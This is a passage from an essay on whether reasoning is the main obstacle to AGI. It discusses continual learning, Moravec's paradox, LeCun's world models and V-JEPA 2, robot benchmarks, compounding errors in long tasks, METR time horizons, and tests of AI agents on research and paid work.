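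In a more speculative proposal, which Patel calls dreaming, the model would build a simulation of its work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a successor to AlphaZero, gives this some support. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, because it simulates dozens of possible continuations for each real step. A program can learn to predict an Atari game fairly accurately, but a company's customers would be much harder to simulate, and a model could learn the wrong lessons from a poor simulation.

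Some online learning is already in use. The programming tool Cursor updates its text-completion model using more than 400 million requests a day. However, the model learns which suggested edits programmers accept in general, and does not adapt to each user. One user's requests would provide far too little data for that method. Engram, a start-up whose founders describe their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model has the kind of information about a company that a long-serving employee would have.

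Google researchers have tried changing the network itself. In their Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, some parameters change quickly in response to new information and others change slowly to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard networks on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and probably only made the model "forget a little bit less". The largest version of HOPE had 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in a real setting.

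A common weakness in the evidence is that a system can do well on a test of forgetting by learning almost nothing new, since it then has little to forget. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues argue in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that researchers have concentrated too much on forgetting and on managing context, when the aim is for systems to become more competent as the world changes. Lampinen similarly thinks that models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. A good test would therefore have to give a system a long series of related jobs and measure whether it learned the later ones in fewer attempts.

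Predictions about when continual learning will work vary widely. In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that it was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning by updating a model's weights may be closer than most people assume. In mid-2026, Patel and Lampinen still described the problem as unsolved. Patel expects gradual progress, with companies releasing early versions well before any system learns like a person.

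### Projects built around experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton proposed a more radical programme in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know, and that agents should instead learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate, and not only from human judgements of their answers. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this kind of learning.

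AlphaZero, which learned without data from human games, is the best precedent for learning from experience. Hassabis also cites it as DeepMind's best past work on the problem, but he cautions that games are much easier than the real world. AlphaZero could play millions of games quickly and always knew who had won. An agent that learns from a patient's heart rate gets slow, noisy results and can't safely try most of its options.

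Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded another company, Oak Lab. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual and finds the idea of a separate training phase strange. The founders say the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", a claim that goes well beyond the 2024 results. They hope to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

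Their reasoning rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Suppose a system can store only one number and has to predict the temperature, which is 10 degrees all winter and 20 all summer. The best fixed guess is 15, which is always wrong by 5. A system that keeps adjusting its number will be right for most of the year. A larger system could store both temperatures and the date of the change, and would not need to keep learning. Under the hypothesis, the world always has more such changes than any system can store.

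*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model in which the agent is a computation running inside its environment, so the environment is always bigger than the agent, however large the agent becomes. The paper scores agents by how complex their future behaviour is while remaining predictable from past experience. By this measure, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In the experiments, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

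This makes the hypothesis precise, but the score rewards finding new things to learn, and many jobs don't. Accounting rules change slowly enough that a newly trained model every few months, with notes about each client, might be adequate. The big world hypothesis matters more for an agent that has to work in unfamiliar places or discover things nobody knows.

### Whether learning is part of reasoning

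If learning is part of reasoning, the bottleneck claim may still hold. Hassabis says that learning and intelligence are synonymous, and Greenblatt points out that people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of their intelligence. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. By these definitions, a model that needs thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from a few lacks something central to general reasoning.

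But learning on the job involves at least working out the right lesson and then retaining it, and people can lose one ability without the other. In 1953, Henry Molaison had surgery for epilepsy that removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet his IQ remained above average. He could still improve at some physical skills through practice, though he didn't remember practising. So in people, reasoning well isn't enough to produce lasting memory. Language models that solve hard problems but don't retain the conversation afterwards seem to show the same separation.

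Working out the lesson is much closer to reasoning. When Astra inferred the rules of an unfamiliar game, it was reasoning and learning at once. A better reasoner should also waste fewer attempts, because it can identify which of its actions caused a failure. If self-distillation or something like it can reliably store such lessons, better reasoning would make lasting learning much more valuable and somewhat easier to achieve. This would support a weaker version of the third part of the bottleneck claim, though somebody would still have to build the storage.

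An AI might discover how to make machines learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers could do this if they lacked a child's ability to learn. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, replied that they would only need to speed up ordinary research, perhaps compressing 5 to 15 years of work into one to three. People have often built machines with abilities they lack themselves, so an AI that can't learn from experience could in principle invent one that can. It may have more trouble judging which experiments are worth running, a skill human scientists learn over years of seeing their own ideas fail.

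## Whether perception and action are harder than reasoning

An older objection to the bottleneck claim comes from robotics. People start a new job with eyes and hands that already work extremely well, and many roboticists think that perception and action are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is a fairly small addition. If they are right, the second part of the claim, that reasoning is the hardest part of AGI to build, is wrong.

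### Moravec and Brooks

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. For example, a robot that plays chess on a real board can choose its moves more easily than it can pick up the pieces.

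Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for so long that people are superb at both and don't notice the difficulty. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it seems hard only because people haven't mastered it.

Brooks (1990) similarly argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He based this on the timing of evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago.

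Brooks built robots with no central reasoner, using layers of simple behaviours to connect their sensors to their motors. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder. A second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made the robot head for distant places. The lowest layer kept working throughout, so the others didn't have to deal with collisions. Brooks saw little need for an internal model, because a robot that looks often enough has current information about its surroundings.

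Kirsh, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a startling amount of activity needs no reasoning. But he argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do, because some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them. The later history of robotics supports Kirsh. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but nobody has got such a robot to use language or do mathematics by adding more layers.

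Brooks also considered the opposite reading of his timeline, in which symbols were the key invention because evolution moved quickly once they appeared. Engineers could then skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols got around less well than his own. Language models are a better test of the idea, and they learned to reason without a body. They may have picked up knowledge of the physical world from text written by people with bodies, but engineers evidently don't have to follow evolution's order.

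### What evolution can show about difficulty

Much of the time used to measure difficulty in the evolutionary argument went into things engineers can skip. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Counting only from the first vertebrates raises the human share of the time from 0.07% to about 0.5%, which is still small.

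A puzzle they take from the economist Robin Hanson is a stronger objection. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Everyone who tries gets one hour, and only the successes become known. In one success, the five times might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easiest locks are recognisable from their short times, but the other three took about equally long, although one is a hundred times as hard as another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because anyone who needed longer ran out of time.

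Life on Earth also had limited time to evolve reasoning, since the Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable, and people could only have evolved on a planet where every necessary step happened in time. We therefore can't tell from the timing alone whether reasoning appeared soon after good eyes and limbs because it was easy to evolve or because a very improbable step happened to come early.

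This selection effect also weakens the popular argument that human-level intelligence can't be very hard to build because blind evolution produced it. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which most planets with life produce such intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. In both, everyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. Philosophers disagree about what follows. Some hold that people should favour hypotheses under which more observers like themselves exist, which would make the first universe overwhelmingly more probable. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people would object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

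They therefore also look at abilities that evolved more than once, because luck is a poor explanation for those. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses separately evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent. This is some evidence that evolving clever animals isn't extremely hard once nervous systems exist.

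If anything, this evidence counts against Brooks's ordering, because eyes and skilled movement evolved in many lines of animals but human-level reasoning appeared only once. The evidence is weak, though, since the first species to reason that well may take over the niche and prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't destroy the case for building human-level AI, but they don't rank perception and reasoning by engineering difficulty.

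### Erdil's predictions about jobs

Erdil (2024), then at Epoch AI, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Like Patel, he thinks the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must mainly have given the brain a method of learning rather than the "billion years of experience" Moravec described.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, or 10^23 to 10^25 by the age of about 30. Leading AI systems have already used at least that much compute in training, and far more data. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still outperform these systems. He expects to find those algorithms in skills such as seeing and moving, which are evolutionarily old and strongly affected survival and reproduction. Research and programming meet neither condition.

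Erdil also suggests that we can recognise such skills because people differ less in them. One reader gave the example that an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk a marathon in nine hours, about 4.5 times the record, but wouldn't beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think. Another reader objected that people differ enormously in gymnastics and basketball. The reply was that those sports aren't the old activities Erdil meant. That is reasonable, but if every physical skill with wide variation counts as new, no example could disprove the rule.

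He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management relatively early. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer. The results of 2026 broadly fit these predictions. Models have saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath and become very strong at programming, while robots haven't replaced plumbers. Art and management are harder to judge because neither has an agreed test.

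This prediction was fairly easy to make, however, because Erdil published it a week after OpenAI announced o3, when rapid progress in mathematics was already visible. One could also have predicted much the same order from the amount of data and the ease of checking answers, without reference to evolution.

Old skills with plentiful data and new skills with scarce data can distinguish between the explanations. Recognising objects is an old skill, and computers became good at it once researchers trained large networks on many labelled photographs. Running a company is a new skill with few usable examples, and Erdil himself expected lack of data to hold AI back there. In both cases, data seems to matter more than evolutionary age. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a later podcast with Erdil, makes the paradox harder to refute by also applying it to common sense and agency, which are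 not mainly matters of perception or movement.

### Whether the paradox is real

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. If 4,000 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, the two kinds of difficulty would be unrelated. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Without those, the remaining 2,000 tasks would show a perfect negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

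*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that what is hard for humans and what is hard for machines are poorly aligned rather than opposite. Erdil disagrees. He thinks the brain works much like an artificial neural network, and that there is a real correlation between human and machine difficulty, hidden because natural selection optimized some abilities more than others. The bottleneck claim doesn't depend on settling this. Whether robots are in fact harder to build than reasoners matters more, and that could be true without any general law about difficulty.

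Narayanan also warns against assuming that robotics will remain hard. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that change had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers lacked suitable hardware. A similar breakthrough could come in robotics.

Narayanan is just as doubtful that reasoning is easy. The programs Moravec admired worked in closed settings, such as stacking blocks, and failed in open ones that required common sense. In January 2026 Narayanan considered expert reasoning in law and science still far from solved, and suggested that the obstacle might be a lack of reliable ways to check answers. The mathematical discoveries later that year are a partial exception, since they are much closer to open-ended research than chess is. But they also fit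 his explanation, because a computer can check a proof.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines should learn about the physical world by watching it. He agrees with Brooks that intelligence should begin with the physical world, but unlike Brooks he puts an internal world model at the centre. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. LeCun wants what *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls an explicit model, which a system can run forward to predict the results of its actions. The tutorial distinguishes this from an implicit model, in which a network has learned similar regularities but has no separate simulator.

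The obvious way to train a model of the physical world is to have it predict the next frame of a video, but much of a frame is unpredictable. Suppose a ball covering 20 pixels rolls steadily past a tree whose leaves cover 1,000 pixels, and each leaf pixel switches at random between 0 and 1. The best guess for each leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, so the leaves contribute an error of about 250 however much the network learns. Predicting the ball in entirely the wrong place would add at most 40, for the 20 pixels where the ball is and the 20 where it isn't. Most of the network's error therefore comes from the leaves, which hardly matter to a robot that has to catch the ball.

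LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an abstract representation instead. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for a hidden part from those for the visible parts. Training adjusts both networks, so the encoder can learn to leave out the leaves and keep the ball. But the encoder could also learn to give every video the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Developers have to prevent this, for example by taking the numbers to be predicted from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training doesn't adjust directly.

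Leaving out irrelevant detail has some precedent. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes how DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules, using a learned model that predicted only what it needed for planning. DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos still generate whole scenes, so even supporters of world models disagree about LeCun's method.

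A JEPA system predicts the representation that each possible action would produce and chooses the action whose prediction is closest to the representation of the goal. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with the robot now at (0, 1) and the goal at (4, 1). If three possible movements have predicted results of (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 3), adding the differences from the goal in both numbers gives 3, 1 and 3, so the robot makes the second movement.

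### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tried this on real robots at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters to predict hidden patches in more than a million hours of internet video, without giving it any information about anyone's actions.

They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network predicted the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the arm. The clips included failures as well as successes, and nobody labelled the tasks or supplied rewards.

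A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system samples random movements, predicts their results, keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal and samples again near them. After several rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, and the system takes a new picture and plans again. The real system represents each picture with about 360,000 numbers instead of two, but the method is the same.

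The team tested it in two labs that did not appear in the training data, using a single low-resolution camera. In three reaching tests, the gripper got within 4 cm of its target. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a rival model trained to imitate over a million examples of robot movement, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. Training on video evidently taught the encoder a lot that was useful for movement. But planning was slow, at about 16 seconds for each action.

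The developers ran these tests themselves, and the tasks were simple. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues also gave the system two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. People had therefore broken the task into steps, much as the General Problem Solver's users had to supply its operators. A robot that clears a table has to plan such steps itself.

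The team also connected the video encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. World models and language models could therefore become parts of the same system, although LeCun presents them as competing approaches.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. AMI Labs plans to release its code openly, and its first partners include Nabla, a health technology company. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, leads AMI Labs' research on world models.

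Reasoning is one of AMI's goals. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes its aim of building systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan". The company expects reasoning to depend on a good world model, and it gave no date for its first world model. V-JEPA 2 predates the company, so it is evidence for the general approach more than for AMI's own work.

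*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun was still calling language models a dead end. He accepts that they are useful for writing code but doubts that they can reach human-level intelligence. Their recent results in mathematics make his view harder to defend as a claim about reasoning, though proving theorems reveals little about whether they could learn to handle a cup.

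### Robots outside their developers' labs

Companies usually choose which robot demonstrations to publish, so independent tests are more informative. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an open model, made by the company Physical Intelligence, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. On tasks the group chose, the model got about 42% of the way through on average. It could often find the right object in a cluttered scene, but it sometimes froze mid-task or misjudged distances.

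Longer jobs were harder. In Stanford's 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, simulated robots had to do 50 household tasks, and the winning entry scored only 26%, even with credit for partial success. Robot models have probably improved since then. Scores can rise very quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so a low score in 2025 is not a reliable guide to performance in late 2026.

Driving shows that machines can master some physical work. Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are now much safer than human drivers. But a car has few controls and has to avoid touching anything, whereas a household robot has to touch almost everything it works on.

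More money could partly solve the shortage of robot data. A thousand robots running day and night would record a million hours in about six weeks, as much as the video used to train V-JEPA 2. If the method worked, the progress would come from scaling rather than a new idea. But the recordings would be of little use if the robots kept repeating a few movements in similar rooms.

### What language models know about the physical world

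Zidan and colleagues argue that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work mainly with text. A possible reply is that a model must learn something about the world to predict text about it well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

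Such implicit models can be unreliable. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions without having learned a coherent map. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible roads, and when they closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

Language models can also build explicit world models by writing code. Astra, for example, wrote programs to simulate the ARC-AGI-3 games and checked the programs' predictions against the screen. This counts against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, but the games had fixed rules and a small grid, which made them easier to simulate in code than a physical object such as a wet towel.

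### Whether physical tasks count

Robotics can't be the bottleneck under definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Perception still matters, since their test includes vision and hearing, but a machine could qualify without being able to pick up a cup. Such a machine could also do a large share of paid work. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages.

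Not all of the remaining jobs require much physical skill. Erdil notes that pharmacists usually work in person but do little that requires complex perception or dexterity. The minimum rule from the earlier toy calculation fits plumbing well, though, because a perfect diagnosis doesn't help the customer if the robot can't turn the valve. If AGI has to include such work, physical skill may well develop last, even if reasoning was harder to invent.

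The third part of the bottleneck claim could still hold if good reasoners made robotics much easier. They could write control software, design better training tasks and build simulations in which robots practise faster than real time. Someone would still have to build the robots and test them on real objects, so the benefit depends largely on how much real practice simulation can replace. Simulators are fairly accurate for rigid objects such as boxes, but much less accurate for cloth, liquids and the friction between a gripper and the object it holds.

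## Whether long tasks need more than reasoning

Much paid work needs no robot, yet AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) often fail to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests that this is more because agents struggle to string actions together than because they lack the skill for single steps. If so, models might already reason well enough for most jobs and only need to become more reliable.

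### How small errors add up

The earlier calculation for the Tower of Hanoi applies to any job that one uncorrected mistake ruins. An agent that gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects itself, completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to 0.5 gives the number of steps it can complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
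|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on such a test, but it makes jobs ten times as long feasible. Halving an agent's error rate doubles the length of job it can finish.

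An agent that catches its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and corrects 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Noticing a mistake usually takes some reasoning, so reliability and reasoning are hard to separate even in this simple model.

### Carrying out somebody else's plan

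Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the totals after those two words are 40 and 25. The model doesn't have to plan, because the researchers choose each word, and the list contains all the knowledge it needs.

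All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce that result. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing both.

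The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did at the 100th turn. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a network trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did better with long records, but wrong answers in the record still made them less accurate.

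Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought stayed accurate at the 100th turn even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deleted their earlier chains of thought, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they also made mistakes while checking.

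In another experiment, the researchers named many words at once and measured the longest sum a model could get right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could sum no more than about six words. GPT-5 with reasoning on managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

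Training models to reason also made them much better at routine execution, which gives some support to the third part of the bottleneck claim, that other abilities follow from reasoning with little extra work. But an ordinary program could do these sums perfectly, and real jobs offer many possible actions and often several workable plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

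### How METR measures long tasks

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks, it pays experts in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

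METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a two-hour horizon as the time an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

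| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

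The first four rows come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The figures for the recent models are probably a little high, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that lowered some estimates by up to 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

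The newest values are the least certain because METR has been running out of tasks that models fail. It also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the human times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now marks every value above 16 hours as unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview mainly shows that the model reached the limit of the test.

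A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can make it much harder for AI or only slightly harder, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 came from progress through this easier range. This doesn't explain growth since then, because later models were already past that range.

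### The gap between 50% and 80%

The simple model also predicts a shorter horizon when users demand more reliability. Whatever the error rate, the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length it completes half the time.

In late 2025, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes for 80%, about 9% as long. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon was very wide, but even at its lower bound of 110 minutes, the 80% horizon would be only 25% as long. The gap may be smaller for newer models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which would be a quarter or less of its 50% horizon.

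A likely cause is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Under the simple model, six runs of a task at GPT-5's 50% horizon would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time, but METR found such uniform results on about two-thirds of the tasks. GPT-5 is therefore more like the earlier example of a model that always misses the same questions than one that makes random slips.

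A small share of impossible tasks is enough to produce the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a model lacks a necessary skill for 16% of tasks at every length and makes errors at a constant rate on the rest. It has to complete about 60% of the remaining tasks to succeed on half of all tasks, but 95% of them to succeed on 80%, which is possible only when the tasks are much shorter. The 80% horizon is then about 9% as long as the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio METR found for Opus 4.5. METR fits a different kind of curve, so this shows only that the explanation could work.

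Self-conditioning would instead bring the two horizons closer together, because if mistakes became more frequent as a job went on, the success rate would stay high for a while and then drop steeply. Imprecise measurement is a more plausible contributor to the gap between them. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slight change in a model's success rate could move its 80% horizon a long way within that range, which includes the 27-minute estimate.

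Long tasks may be hard partly because they involve more kinds of problem. If a model can't solve 2% of all kinds of problem, a project that involves 34 kinds has about a 50% chance of including at least one it can't solve. The arithmetic is the same as for random errors, but running the project again won't help, since the model will fail at the same place.

### Research with no answer key

METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work by giving them research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a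 model's predictions may be unreliable.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. They also fixed nearly all the technical faults they met, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors, who graded the results as if for a leading conference, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

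The agents' first ideas were good and similar to the authors' own, but the agents gave up on most of them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left. It wrote a paper claiming that no approach of that kind could work, which Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called a "'proof by example' fallacy".

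The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had similar problems, but this agent used up its budget in just over two days.

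Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. The team also discloses that some of its core members were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. More reasoning effort had improved the results over earlier trial runs, so stronger models might do better. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits its use for AI research.

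A larger set of tests supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that rapid progress continued where a program could check the answer. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument needn't take long, so task length can't be the whole problem.

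Agents can fall short on long projects even when their work is scored automatically. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already spent about two years improving. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each further 1% gain, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. With up to $10,000 each, the two best agents achieved 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

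### Paid work

Results on paid work depend heavily on how much of the job a test includes. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that professionals based on their own work and that take an expert about seven hours on average. In autumn 2025, graders who didn't know who had done the work rated Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert on nearly half of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released soon afterwards, used 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them.

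The freelance projects were generally longer, but GDPval's tasks took most of a working day, so length alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Many projects involved drawings, video or 3D models, and agents often delivered damaged files, left parts out or produced amateurish work. Both results are about a year old, and newer AI models probably do better.

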